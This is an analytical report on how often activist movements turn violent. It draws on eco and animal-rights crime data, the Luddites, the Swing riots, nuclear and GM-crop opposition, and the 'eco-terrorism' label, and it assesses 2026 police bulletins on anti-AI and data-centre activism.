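*Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Criminal Attacks by Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups* (Carson, LaFree and Dugan, 2012) provides the most detailed evidence on a comparable movement. The study checked more than 2,200 entries from twelve sources and removed duplicates, which left 1,069 crimes between 1970 and 2007. It then applied the Global Terrorism Database's definition of terrorism, which requires the use or threat of illegal force to pursue a political or social goal through fear, coercion or intimidation. In practice, the main test was whether a crime permanently damaged property. Setting fire to an animal-testing facility counted as terrorism, while minor vandalism and most releases of animals did not.

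By that test, 187 of the incidents, about 17%, were terrorist attacks. Ten incidents caused injuries, and nine of those injured only one person. The only fatal incident was in February 1990, when someone shot Hyram Kitchen, the dean of a veterinary school in Tennessee, a month after threats to kill one veterinary dean every month for a year. Nobody claimed the murder, and investigators never established that an animal-rights group was responsible.

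Property damage was far more common than harm to people. Where the sources gave a figure, the average loss was about $815,000, and one arson at a condominium complex in San Diego cost an estimated $50 million. This can fairly be called a violent fringe if sabotage counts as violence, but very little of what it did harmed people.

Carson and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed many small offences, so the true share of serious ones is likely to be lower than 17%. They also acknowledge that their largest sources include industry bodies with an interest in the subject, such as the Foundation for Biomedical Research, which had helped to pass a federal law against "animal enterprise terrorism".

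The death toll also depends on how the researchers classified Kaczynski. He killed three people in the United States during the years the dataset covers, but the total is only one death, so Carson and colleagues cannot have included him. Had they classified him as an environmentalist, as others have, the total would have been four.

Other researchers have reached very different totals for roughly the same movement. *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks* (Chermak, Freilich and colleagues, 2013) counts only the most serious crimes by two underground networks, the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front. It also cites two earlier counts, one an FBI official gave to Congress and one from a doctoral dissertation.

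| Count | Years | What it includes | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI testimony (2002) | 1996–2002 | Criminal acts | Over 600 |
| Young's dissertation (2004) | 1993–2003 | "Terrorism" | Over 1,400 |
| Carson and colleagues | 1970–2007 | Crimes, including 187 terrorist attacks | 1,069 |
| Chermak and colleagues | 1995–2010 | Arson and bombing by the two Fronts | 239 |

Young found more "terrorism" in eleven years than Carson and colleagues found crime of any kind in 38. Even fires are hard to count consistently. Carson and colleagues recorded 103 incidents involving incendiaries or explosives, while Chermak and colleagues recorded 239 in a much shorter period, and no deaths among them. Part of the gap may come from how each team defined an incident. Chermak and colleagues describe eight vehicle fires at one California dealership as a spree of distinct incidents, but another researcher could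 easily have counted them as one.

Both datasets show a steep fall from the peak in the early 2000s, but the targets also changed. In Carson and colleagues' data, incidents fell by 79% between 2001 and 2007, yet those directed at particular people peaked in 2005, when they made up almost half of the year's total. Over the whole period, such incidents made up 19% of the total, with a higher share among animal-rights crimes (26%) than environmental ones (5%), perhaps because an animal-rights campaigner can more easily name the individual researcher responsible. If so, that is a bad sign for AI, because a few of the field's executives are very famous.

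### Attacks on AI companies and data centres in 2026

The closest thing to a current count covers data centres. *United States and Canada Overview* (2026), from ACLED, a nonprofit that records protest and political violence worldwide, counted close to 75 American demonstrations against data-centre construction in the first four months of 2026. More than 40% of them took place in April. The only violent act it reported in connection with data centres was the Indianapolis shooting.

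The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) describes opposition to automation in the United States before April as largely symbolic, citing "coning", in which activists put traffic cones on driverless taxis to make them stop. By July, the centre had also reported, in *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), a township treasurer in Michigan who resigned citing death threats, a disrupted plot to kill senior officials at a White House event, and Dutch members of Extinction Rebellion who threw balloons of chemicals at a Microsoft data centre. The alleged White House plotters had a range of grievances, including data centres' water use.

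If only completed attacks on people's homes in the United States count as attacks on AI, there have been two, on Altman's home and the councilman's. Including the threats, the plot and the balloons brings the total to five. Only the attack on Altman's home has a known connection to fear of extinction. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* is right that two incidents do not establish a unified movement. They do not establish a trend either, particularly since they happened within a week of each other.

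The Soufan Center also searched social networks, mainly X and Reddit, for a year and found hundreds of posts about data centres with threatening language. Most of the direct threats were against infrastructure, not people, and many of the rest looked rhetorical. The centre says the threatening posts were a small fraction of the hostile ones but doesn't say how many hostile posts it found, so readers can't calculate a rate.

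### Per protest, per member or per sympathiser

The rate of violence depends on what the number of attacks is divided by, so even a perfect list of attacks would not give a single rate.

Organised demonstrations in the United States are very rarely violent. An analysis in Waging Nonviolence (2025) covered 4,770 protests against President Trump in April and May 2025. It found injuries to participants or damage to property at two (0.04%), injuries to police at three and arrests at 20. By contrast, riots make up 11.3% of the more than one million protests and riots worldwide in ACLED's *Raleigh Report* (2026), which covers about six years. But ACLED's "riots" include mob violence that did not begin as a protest, and they cluster around elections and political crises in countries such as India, Peru and Bangladesh.

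The rate of violence per protest is a reasonable measure of whether marches are safe to attend, but a bad measure of clandestine violence, which happens away from protests. It can also change quickly when the danger from violent individuals has not. One shooting alongside 75 demonstrations is a rate of 1.3%. Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) reported that opponents of data centres held 142 protests on 18 July 2026. Adding only those protests to the denominator lowers the rate to 0.5%.

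Dividing by the number of protesters instead of protests would help, but few people count protesters. The Crowd Counting Consortium's *US Protest Events*, a database run from two American universities, has a crowd size for only about 30% of events, and large gatherings are much more likely to have one. Adding up only the known crowds therefore leaves out most protests. Assuming that the other 70% were equally large would overestimate the number of protesters and make the movement look more peaceful than it is.

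The rate of violence per member matters most for the accusation that the groups themselves are violent. Calculating it requires a membership list that includes the attackers, but many attackers are not on one. Chermak and colleagues found evidence of attendance at movement protests in only about 6% of their records on convicted arsonists and bombers. Their public sources would miss some attendance, but the figure is low enough to suggest that most of these attackers did not start out in lawful campaigning. Dividing these attackers' crimes by the membership of lawful environmental groups would wrongly attribute them to those groups.

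A per-member rate of lawbreaking can also mislead. Carson and colleagues interviewed 25 environmental and animal-rights activists, of whom eight, almost a third, had criminal records from their activism. But most of the offences were minor, such as trespass, and the sample was not random. Counting Stop AI's arrests for blocking doors would produce a similarly alarming and uninformative figure.

The rate of violence can be calculated per sympathiser. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their homes. That is more than 180 million adults, so one shooting gives a rate too small to mean much. For AI safety, the equivalent group would be everyone who thinks AI might cause human extinction, and estimates of its size vary greatly with the wording of the survey question.

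Activists can get a low rate of violence by dividing the number of attackers by the number of sympathisers, and critics can get a high one by dividing by the few thousand people active on a forum. The second rate is more informative about the forum, provided that the critics also count the attackers who never used it.

### A warning sign applied to 100,000 people

Rarity also limits what police or moderators can learn from a warning sign, even a good one. In an invented example, 100,000 people sympathise with a cause and five of them would attack someone. Four of the five show a warning sign, such as a certain kind of post, but so do 1% of the other 99,995, or about 1,000 people who would not attack anyone.

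| Invented example | Would attack | Would not attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the sign | 4 | 1,000 | 1,004 |
| Does not show it | 1 | 98,995 | 98,996 |
| Total | 5 | 99,995 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,004 people with the sign, four are dangerous, or about 0.4%. The proportion is this low even though 80% of attackers have the sign and 99% of everyone else do not, because harmless people far outnumber attackers. A more sensitive sign would barely help, since the proportion would rise only to 0.5% even if all five attackers had it.

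The sign is still useful, because it raises the chance that a given sympathiser is dangerous about eightyfold, from 5 in 100,000 to about 4 in 1,000. A moderator who sends a worried private message to all 1,004 people who show it does little harm and may reach the four who are dangerous. But a police force that opened a terrorism file on each of them would put 1,000 innocent people under suspicion and still miss one attacker.

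Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the sign wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless people instead of 1%, about 4 in 104 of those flagged would be dangerous. The Counter Extremism Project advises analysts not to treat opposition to AI as a warning sign in itself, but to check whether someone has picked out a target, scouted it, acquired the means to attack it or begun to act. Those signs should produce far fewer false alarms than angry language, because few harmless people scout an executive's house. But they usually appear late and where forum moderators can't see them.

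The example also assumes that the number of attackers is known to be five. Nobody knows how many, if any, there are among AI-safety sympathisers. If there were 50, about 4% of the people flagged would be attackers, and if there were zero, none would be.

### What zero attacks can rule out

An activist group accused of extremism may reply that none of its members has ever attacked anyone. This is more reassuring if the group has many members.

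Suppose each of a group's *n* members independently has the same probability *p* of attacking someone within a year. The chance that nobody attacks is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a year passes without an attack, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance is 5%, because any higher *p* would make such a year even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

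If a group has 1,000 members and none of them attacks anyone within a year, the upper bound is 3 in 1,000, or 300 per 100,000. That is sixty times the rate in the invented example. A group would need 60,000 members and a year without an attack for the bound to fall to 5 per 100,000. A small group's clean record is therefore compatible both with the group being harmless and with a rate of violence that would worry the police.

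The calculation also needs several assumptions that are doubtful here:

- **Nobody missed an attack.** Police made an arrest in only about 34% of the incidents that Chermak and colleagues studied. If an attacker had only that chance of being identified as a member, the bound would be nearly 9/*n* instead of 3/*n*.
- **Members act independently.** Almost 79% of the perpetrators in the same study belonged to informal groups. If friends radicalise one another, 1,000 people in 50 close circles provide much less evidence than 1,000 strangers.
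- **The rate stays the same.** Britain's mast fires came in a burst after a new rumour, and years of quiet beforehand would have given no warning. A shock such as mass unemployment or a serious AI accident could have a similar effect.
- **The group defined its membership beforehand.** A group that disowns every attacker afterwards will always have a count of zero.

The last assumption matters most for PauseAI, because Moreno-Gama used its public server without having a role in the group. If the population is people who had taken part in its campaigns, he is not in it and the count of attacks stays at zero. If the population is everyone who had joined the server, a conviction would make the count one. The upper bound would then be about 4.7/*n*, and the rate could not be zero. Both populations are legitimate, but a critic who counts him must divide by all the server's users, and PauseAI cannot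 count those users as peaceful supporters while leaving him out.

The same rule can be used to test the claim that sabotage is safe for people. Chermak and colleagues recorded 239 arsons and bombings without a death. Three divided by 239 is about 1.3%, so that record is still compatible with roughly one such attack in 80 killing someone. The possible rate is higher if the attacks by a single careful cell count as one piece of evidence.

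## Machine-breaking, nuclear power, modified crops and the "eco-terrorism" label

After the attack on Altman's home, the economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he saw parallels with the late nineteenth century: technology is moving fast, people are anxious and "the institutions are lagging". His remark suggests a common explanation for such violence, that people attack a technology or its owners when nobody in power listens to them. This fits some historical cases well, but it must also account for people who were ignored and stayed peaceful.

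### The Luddites

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816, in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. "Luddite" now means someone who hates technology, but Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, found that the Luddites' complaints differed by region. Nottinghamshire's framework knitters rented their frames, mostly from merchants called hosiers, and were paid a set price per piece. They objected when hosiers lowered those prices and used wide frames to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from flat cloth. Knitters had long used wide frames for other goods without dispute. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, faced a machine that would abolish their trade. In Lancashire and Cheshire, weavers attacked power looms. A wartime trade depression and two bad harvests had made all of them poorer.

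Few of these workers could vote, and trade unions were illegal, but they could petition Parliament and negotiate with employers. The Nottinghamshire knitters alternated between negotiating and breaking frames. Early in 1811, some of them removed a part from the frames that made cut-ups, which stopped the machines without lasting damage. The hosiers would not compromise, and in March a crowd broke 50 frames. Two weeks later, the hosiers recommended a return to the old prices, and a truce held through the summer. Violence fell again in December, after the hosiers promised to consider the workers' grievances, but rose when many hosiers ignored the agreement. By the end of January 1812, frame-breakers were destroying nearly a hundred frames a week.

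Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters scattered across dozens of villages had no strike fund and could not easily stop others from taking their work, but they could stop the work by breaking the frames. He argued that wrecking was at least as effective as any other pressure available to such workers before national trade unions. After a campaign of arson in 1802, for instance, Wiltshire's cloth finishers delayed new machines by more than a decade. Hobsbawm was writing to defend the early labour movement, and he admitted that he couldn't tell how much of such successes was due to the workers and how much to employers' own dislike of the machines.

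His account fits Nottinghamshire better than Yorkshire, where the croppers had little left to bargain over. Parliament had repealed the old laws restricting cloth-finishing machinery in 1809, and Randall writes that the croppers saw no point in "a dialogue with no listeners". From February 1812 they smashed machines in small workshops, whose owners mostly gave in. The large mills were harder to attack. In April, William Cartwright and some soldiers fought off an assault on his fortified mill at Rawfolds, and two attackers died of their wounds. A week later someone shot at Cartwright and missed. At the end of the month, gunmen killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, as he rode home from market.

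Horsfall had mounted cannon at his mill, and the *Leeds Mercury* thought his killers shot him because the building was too well defended. He also openly despised the croppers, so that may not have been the only reason. If the newspaper was right, guarding a building can lead attackers to target its owner instead.

The government treated the Luddite unrest as a threat to the state. Richard Ryder, the Home Secretary, called it "a system bordering almost on insurrection", and historians still disagree about whether he was right. E. P. Thompson thought the movement was close to revolution, while Malcolm Thomis saw an industrial dispute. John Dinwiddy found that the Luddites became involved with political radicals in the northern counties, but found no sign of this in the Midlands.

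Frame-breaking was already punishable by up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony when Parliament made it punishable by death in March 1812. UK Parliament's *The Frame Breaking Act* lists among the offences forcing a way into a workshop with intent to destroy the stockings on a frame. In Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, one speaker objected that the law might take lives without preventing any offences. Nottingham's town clerk, who wanted the frame-breakers crushed, had warned that his informers would stop talking if their evidence could hang someone.

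The army probably did more than the Act to end the attacks. Hobsbawm counts 12,000 troops, while Randall cites an estimate of 35,000 that includes local militia. The authorities also used spies, night arrests and probably torture. In January 1813 they hanged three men at York for Horsfall's murder, as recounted in Luddite Bicentenary's *The execution of George Mellor, William Thorpe & Thomas Smith* (2013). Eight days later they hanged 14 more, some for the assault on Rawfolds, according to Executed Today's *1813*. The new Act covered only the knitting and lace trades, so the courts sentenced these men under other laws.

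The Luddites murdered one employer. Mill owners, their guards and soldiers killed at least eight rioters during attacks, and the state then hanged 17 men at York alone.

By then the knitters had tried lawful means again. In April 1812 they gathered more than 10,000 signatures within days for a bill to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected it in a single afternoon in July (Luddite Bicentenary, *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords*, 2012). One peer attacked the idea of a minimum wage, so the bill might have failed even if the county had been quieter. But Randall thinks that continuing disorder, including the attempted murder of a hosier that April, helped the bill's opponents.

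### The Swing riots

In 1830, farm labourers across southern and eastern England rose against threshing machines, which separate grain from its husk. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. The labourers had no vote, but some magistrates sympathised with them, and some advised farmers to stop using the machines. The uprising became known as the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the invented name signed on threatening letters. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. They also set fires, looted and demanded higher wages, but historians know of nobody they killed.

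Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for records of the machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

That comparison alone doesn't show that machines caused riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, for example, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as a natural experiment. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay therefore made a parish less likely to have a machine, but it had no obvious reason to affect unrest otherwise, and before 1830 it had no measurable relationship with unrest. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines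 as parishes with none, and about half as many riots in 1830–32.

The study's estimate of the size of the effect is much less certain. A simple regression gives about 0.4 extra riots per machine, while the soil method gives more than six. Part of the gap probably comes from machines missing from the data. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had a newspaper advertisement mentioning one.

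The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where a labourer could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families kept animals. Caprettini and Voth call both findings suggestive, because the soil method did not work well on smaller groups of parishes.

The army suppressed the riots and courts passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted. Hobsbawm nevertheless judged the riots the most effective episode of machine-breaking. The labourers soon lost their wage gains, but threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". The riots may also have helped bring about the electoral reform of 1832.

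### Nuclear power

The movement against nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI-safety activism, because its supporters mainly feared a disaster that had not yet happened to them. They also had more lawful options than the Luddites, including licensing hearings, courts, elections and sometimes a referendum. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly not to open a completed reactor.

Protesters also broke the law in large numbers, nearly always without violence. In 1975 thousands of people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany, and the authorities eventually abandoned the reactor. In 1977 police arrested 1,414 people at an occupation in Seabrook, New Hampshire, where the organisers had required everyone to train in non-violence. The state's governor called the occupiers terrorists. One of the two reactors planned at Seabrook opened in 1990.

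A few opponents of nuclear power used violence. In 1982, a Swiss activist fired rockets at the unfinished Superphénix reactor in France, injuring nobody. A police grenade had killed a demonstrator at the site in 1977. In the United States, police arrested members of a small group in 1989 over damage to a ski lift and plans to attack nuclear facilities in three states. *The Threat of Eco-Terrorism* (Jarboe, 2002) reported that all of them pleaded guilty and that the longest sentence was six years.

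The worst violence took place at Lemóniz in the Basque Country. ETA, an armed separatist group, killed three workers with bombs in 1978 and 1979 and later murdered two of the project's senior engineers. Spain never opened the plant, but it is hard to say how much the killings contributed. Large peaceful protests had also opposed it, and the national moratorium that finally ended the project also stopped reactors that ETA had not attacked. ETA was killing people for other reasons before it took up the nuclear issue, so these murders are weak evidence of what ordinary opponents of the plant were likely to do. But they are evidence that a violent group can adopt a popular cause.

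### Genetically modified crops

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops feared the plants would harm wildlife, spread their genes to neighbouring fields and give a few companies control over seed. They could lobby regulators and boycott the products, and both worked well in Europe. The European Union approved no new GM crops for cultivation between 1998 and 2004, and British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

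Some opponents of modified crops also destroyed property, either openly or in secret. In 1999, 28 Greenpeace activists cut down a trial field of maize in Norfolk in daylight and waited for the police. They argued in court that they were protecting neighbouring crops, and a jury acquitted them of criminal damage. In France, groups of "volunteer reapers" pulled up trial plots in public and accepted fines and some prison sentences. On the last night of 1999, members of the Earth Liberation Front secretly set fire to a university building in Michigan that housed GM research, causing about $1 million in damage. One of them, Marie Mason, later received almost 22 years in prison for this and other crimes.

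Pulling up modified maize and setting fire to a building are both sabotage, but a fire can kill people, while pulling up maize is very unlikely to. Neither led to a campaign of killing. US farmers planted GM crops on a huge scale despite the opposition, and the movement there did not become more violent as it lost.

### Theodore Kaczynski

Kaczynski's campaign against industrial society killed three people and injured 23. In 1995 he offered to stop if a major newspaper published his manifesto. The *Washington Post* printed it, his brother recognised the ideas and style, and police arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. He received a life sentence and died in prison in 2023.

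Kaczynski's influence on other extremists came late. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* quotes him as writing that he had no one able to spend much time helping with his research until 2011. That year Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway, copied passages from Kaczynski into his own manifesto, and Individualists Tending Towards the Wild began sending mail bombs in Mexico. Kaczynski disowned the Mexican group in 2012 and later rejected the white supremacism of the eco-fascists who admired him. His case shows why a writer or a movement shouldn't be judged only by who quotes them, even when the writer is himself a murderer.

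### Do ignored grievances cause violence?

The best evidence that concessions reduce violence comes from Nottinghamshire, where frame-breaking fell after the hosiers made concessions and rose after they broke their promises. The workers, employers and machines were the same throughout, which makes other explanations less likely, although worsening trade in late 1811 is a possible one. But the hosiers made their offers after workers had broken frames, so the knitters may have learned that violence worked.

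The Swing riots are a useful check because Caprettini and Voth included parishes without riots, which accounts of famous riots tend to leave out. Nearly three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded threshing machine had no riot, although labourers there had also lost winter work and had no more of a vote than the rioters. However, the study measures the effect of machines, not the effect of being ignored, because too few labourers had a political voice to compare with those who had none.

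Handloom weavers are a clearer counterexample. After riots against power looms in 1826, they spent years petitioning for a minimum wage while their earnings collapsed. Neither a parliamentary inquiry in the 1830s nor the royal commission that followed led to the protection they had asked for. The weavers did not return to breaking looms on a large scale. Some joined the Chartists, who campaigned for the vote mostly by petition but sometimes rioted. Opponents of the Seabrook plant also protested for more than a decade without stopping it, and they did not turn to bombing.

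Violence also came from people who were not waiting for a response to their demands. Kaczynski wanted something no government could have granted, and ETA was fighting a separate campaign for Basque independence. Being ignored may make violence more likely, but it is clearly not enough to cause it.

Several other conditions could explain why the Luddites turned violent and the opponents of Seabrook did not. The Luddites were losing their income during a food shortage, and English workers had broken machines in disputes for more than a century. The nuclear protesters mostly had secure livelihoods, a vote and training in non-violence. A handful of cases cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. For AI, the comparison suggests that sudden, concentrated job losses are a more worrying source of mass unrest than fear of extinction, which is closer to the fear of a reactor accident. Because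 the comparison is between mass movements, it offers no reassurance about individuals like Kaczynski.

### The history of "eco-terrorism"

POV's *If a Tree Falls* (2011) credits the word "eco-terrorism" to Ron Arnold, an American campaigner against environmental regulation who became executive vice president of a group affiliated with the mining and timber industries. He used it in *Eco-Terrorism*, a 1983 article in Reason magazine. POV gives his definition as a "crime committed to save nature", but the wording in the article is "deliberate destruction of the artifacts of industrial civilization in the name of environmental protection". Under either definition, an act can be eco-terrorism without endangering people.

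Arnold began with four acts of sabotage. In one, bombers destroyed the transformers at a Canadian power substation, causing $6 million in damage. In another, someone pulled up the survey stakes for a planned road, at a cost of about $5,000. He also described protesters roughing up a crew spraying herbicide in Oregon. These acts were serious enough to worry about, but the word "eco-terrorism" put the bombers in the same category as whoever pulled up the stakes.

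Arnold also accused mainstream groups of benefiting from the saboteurs. He urged the Sierra Club, one of the largest American environmental groups, to disavow advocates of destroying industrial civilisation. Its director replied that the club had no more duty to denounce extremists than the political parties did, and Arnold treated this refusal as indirect support for sabotage. But he also cited research suggesting that moderates who publicly deplore radicals still gain from them, because their own demands look reasonable by comparison. Taken together, these arguments make a group suspect whether or not it condemns violence. Moderates may gain in this way, but that would not show that they encouraged the sabotage.

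The term appeared in congressional testimony five years later, and some scholars took the threat seriously. Taylor (1998) reports in *Religion violence and radical environmentalism* that Brent Smith predicted ecoterrorism would be a major threat before 2000. Martha Lee warned that the most dangerous groups would be those with a "millenarian belief structure", which expect the existing world to end. Arnold then used her work to support his claim that ecoterrorism was already widespread.

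By 2002 the FBI had its own definition of eco-terrorism, which covered criminal violence against "innocent victims or property" for environmental reasons. Jarboe, the head of its domestic terrorism section, called the Animal Liberation Front a terrorist group in testimony to Congress, but acknowledged that it discouraged harm to people and had generally avoided it. Lewis (2005), another FBI official, told a Senate committee in May that such movements were among "today's most serious domestic terrorism threats". He said extremists had claimed more than 1,200 "criminal incidents" since 1990. Most of these extremists had avoided violence against people, he said, but their rhetoric and tactics were getting worse.

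Five days later the FBI published a web page on his testimony, *When Talk Turns to Terror* (2005). There the FBI described the 1,200 criminal incidents in his testimony as "crimes and acts of domestic terrorism", with examples ranging from firebombing apartment complexes to spray-painting cars.

At the hearing, the committee's chairman, James Inhofe, said it was "only a matter of time" before the two Liberation Fronts killed someone. The Independent's *Eco-militants are greatest terrorist threat, warns FBI* reported that he mentioned the mainstream animal-rights group PETA alongside them, and that Senator Frank Lautenberg deplored the violence but objected to "this loose characterisation". More than twenty years later, neither Front has killed anyone, according to HSToday. Long prison sentences may be part of the reason, so this does not prove Inhofe wrong about the risk at the time.

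Lewis had asked Congress for a wider law, and the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act became law in November 2006. It applies to people who set out to damage or interfere with a business or laboratory that uses animals. They break the law if they intentionally damage its property, or if they use threats, vandalism or harassment to put someone in reasonable fear of death or serious injury. The Act also protects people and companies connected to the business, such as its suppliers. The maximum sentence is 20 years if the economic damage exceeds $1 million, and life if someone dies. Despite years of debate about eco-terrorism, the Act does not cover attacks on behalf of the environment unless the target uses animals.

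The Act exempts peaceful protest that the Constitution protects, and it does not count losses from a lawful boycott as economic damage. Prosecutors have still used it against conduct close to such protest. In 2009 they charged four people in California over demonstrations at the homes of animal researchers, where they had chanted, chalked slogans and handed out leaflets. A judge dismissed the case the following year because the indictment did not specify what crime they were accused of committing. The Act also attaches the word "terrorism" to crimes that few people would describe that way. Two men who released about 2,000 mink from an Illinois farm argued that the label was unconstitutional, but a federal appeals court rejected their argument in 2017.

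Scholars disagree about whether the label was ever justified. Beck's *On the Radical Cusp* applied the word "ecoterrorist" to 84 events in the United States between 1998 and 2005. In NYU Press' *Ecoterrorism*, David Pellow called the term "doublespeak" and described how conservative politicians brought it from Arnold's writing into national debate. Michael Loadenthal, who compiled incidents from around the world, argued in the Fletcher Security Review that the Earth Liberation Front's actions fell short of terrorism because there had been practically no deliberate deadly attacks on civilians.

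Hirsch-Hoefler and Mudde (2014) took a middle position in *Ecoterrorism*, arguing that the term should apply to only a small proportion of the actions of radical environmental and animal-rights activists. In Good Authority's *Ecoterrorism*, they added that the FBI's ranking of the threat would have stunned most scholars of political violence, who had until recently paid little attention to the subject.

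Their position seems the most reasonable. Loadenthal's objection depends on a definition of terrorism that leaves out attacks on property, and many definitions include them. Pellow is right about where the term came from, but an industry campaigner can give an accurate name to a real crime. The Earth Liberation Front caused $12 million in damage in 1998 when it burned down parts of a Colorado ski resort to stop the resort's expansion. "Terrorism" is at least a defensible word for that, but it is much harder to defend for spray-painting a car.

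## Police bulletins and company security programmes that list activism as a threat

An industry campaigner coined the word "eco-terrorism", and the FBI defined it about two decades later. The term "anti-tech violent extremism", by contrast, became public when reporters found it in unpublished police documents. The passages they have quoted mention opponents of data centres far more often than people who want a pause in AI development.

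### The documents Wired obtained

In May 2026 the magazine *Wired* described more than 1,000 pages of reports from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers, which are offices where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into…* quotes analysts at the New York City police's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau, who wrote that AI might create a "chaotic atmosphere" within five years, that this might fuel large protests, and that the protests might turn into civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". This forecast depends on three guesses, and the quoted passage gives no probability for any of them. If each had an even chance of coming true, the chance of all three would be one in eight.

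*Wired* found that the term "anti-tech violent extremism" appears in no public FBI or DHS report on domestic extremism. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* described the term as a new classification in American domestic security. That may be premature, because the quoted phrase comes from a city police bureau, and neither outlet quotes a document in which the FBI or DHS adopts it as a formal category. The FBI told Gizmodo only that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and federal crimes.

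The New York analysts highlighted the arrest and trial of Jack LaSota, the blogger at the centre of the Zizians. According to Attack of the Fanboy, a games website that summarised *Wired*'s story, they were also watching for people with "paranoid views regarding AI" and thought LaSota's followers might inspire others. The Zizians are a poor example of anti-technology violence, since none of the four killings linked to them has a known connection to stopping AI. The word "paranoid" is also hard to apply, because a safety researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance of human extinction above 10% would sound paranoid to an officer who had never heard the argument.

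Other reports covered much milder behaviour. Several fusion centers tracked town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres. According to Riethmüller's *Internal documents*, the files also mention demonstrations against Tesla, and one report flagged a nonprofit's video about the harms of data centres. A private monitoring company also reported a Discord server where people called for violence against technology executives and power plants. Police have an obvious reason to look at that server, but it is hard to see why they would need to look at the video.

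Computing also describes a Virginia bulletin about anti-government extremists who might conduct "pre-operational planning" around technology sites. Critics objected that some of the behaviour it listed as suspicious, such as taking photographs or observing security, is common at lawful protests. Both an arsonist and a resident preparing for a planning hearing might photograph a site. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, said that reports of suspicious activity are "incredibly unreliable" and let officers see what they want to see.

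### The Philadelphia bulletin

The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department, wrote the bulletin that outsiders can examine most closely. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (2026) made it public. It appears to date from 4 December 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could…*, which could not independently verify it. That date is four months before the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco.

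The analysts' main judgement, held with "medium confidence", was that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres. They acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans" against any site near Philadelphia. Federal intelligence analysts use "likely" to mean a probability of roughly 55 to 80%, and "confidence" to describe the quality of the evidence. If the Philadelphia analysts used the words the same way, their claim was modest, because "interested" can cover anything from a joke to a plot. But they also wrote that extremists "will likely escalate their targeting", which assumes the targeting had already begun.

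Their sources were news articles, one journal article and DHS reports on public online material. One anonymous user wanted to "burn down" data centres. A post on an anti-capitalist blog called for a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI" and included a cartoon of a computer stuck with arrows. Moreno-Gama used the same reference to *Dune* as his username. A Facebook meme joked about feeling "morally obligated to sabotage" data centres, and the Intercept found versions of it elsewhere that named no particular target. The version shared locally was more worrying, because the analysts reported that commenters had discussed a proposed Amazon data centre near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a "potential target".

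The analysts also mentioned online talk of attacks ranging from hoax calls to the use of nuclear material. Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil-rights lawyer, thought this was an effort to "hype up the threat where there may be no threat at all". The nuclear example suggests that the analysts collected such talk without asking whether anyone could carry out the attacks.

The bulletin is most open to criticism for its list of "indicators of an increased threat". There are four:

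- "more disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning speech and assembly that the US Constitution protects
- small acts of vandalism
- online calls to boycott or protest against local data centres
- "extensive criticism of higher utility bills"

Only vandalism is plainly a crime. Police need to plan for crowds, and the analysts may have used "threat" loosely, but their bulletin was about violent extremists and they sent it to other agencies through a national network. Most Americans oppose having a data centre nearby, so officers will hear complaints about electricity bills almost anywhere a developer proposes one. Because so many harmless people make these complaints, treating them as a warning sign would produce even more false alarms than the sign in the earlier example.

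Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, replied that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not treat lawful activity or speech as criminal. Nobody had called a boycott a crime, but Gripp did not address Hetznecker's complaint that the analysts had treated political opposition as a breeding ground for something worse. He also declined to tell the Inquirer whether police were still monitoring the debate.

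The US Capitol Police, who protect Congress, were more careful in an April 2026 note written after the shooting at the Indianapolis councilman's home. Klippenstein's *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics* presents the note as spying on public opposition, but the police wrote that they were "not investigating any data center-motivated threats to Members of Congress". The note has padding, including a page on threats to Altman, whom the Capitol Police do not protect. But it does separate angry posts from actionable threats. It quotes one post promising "violence over words" if politicians kept voting for data centres and another calling it "logical" to threaten politicians, and judges that neither was actionable.

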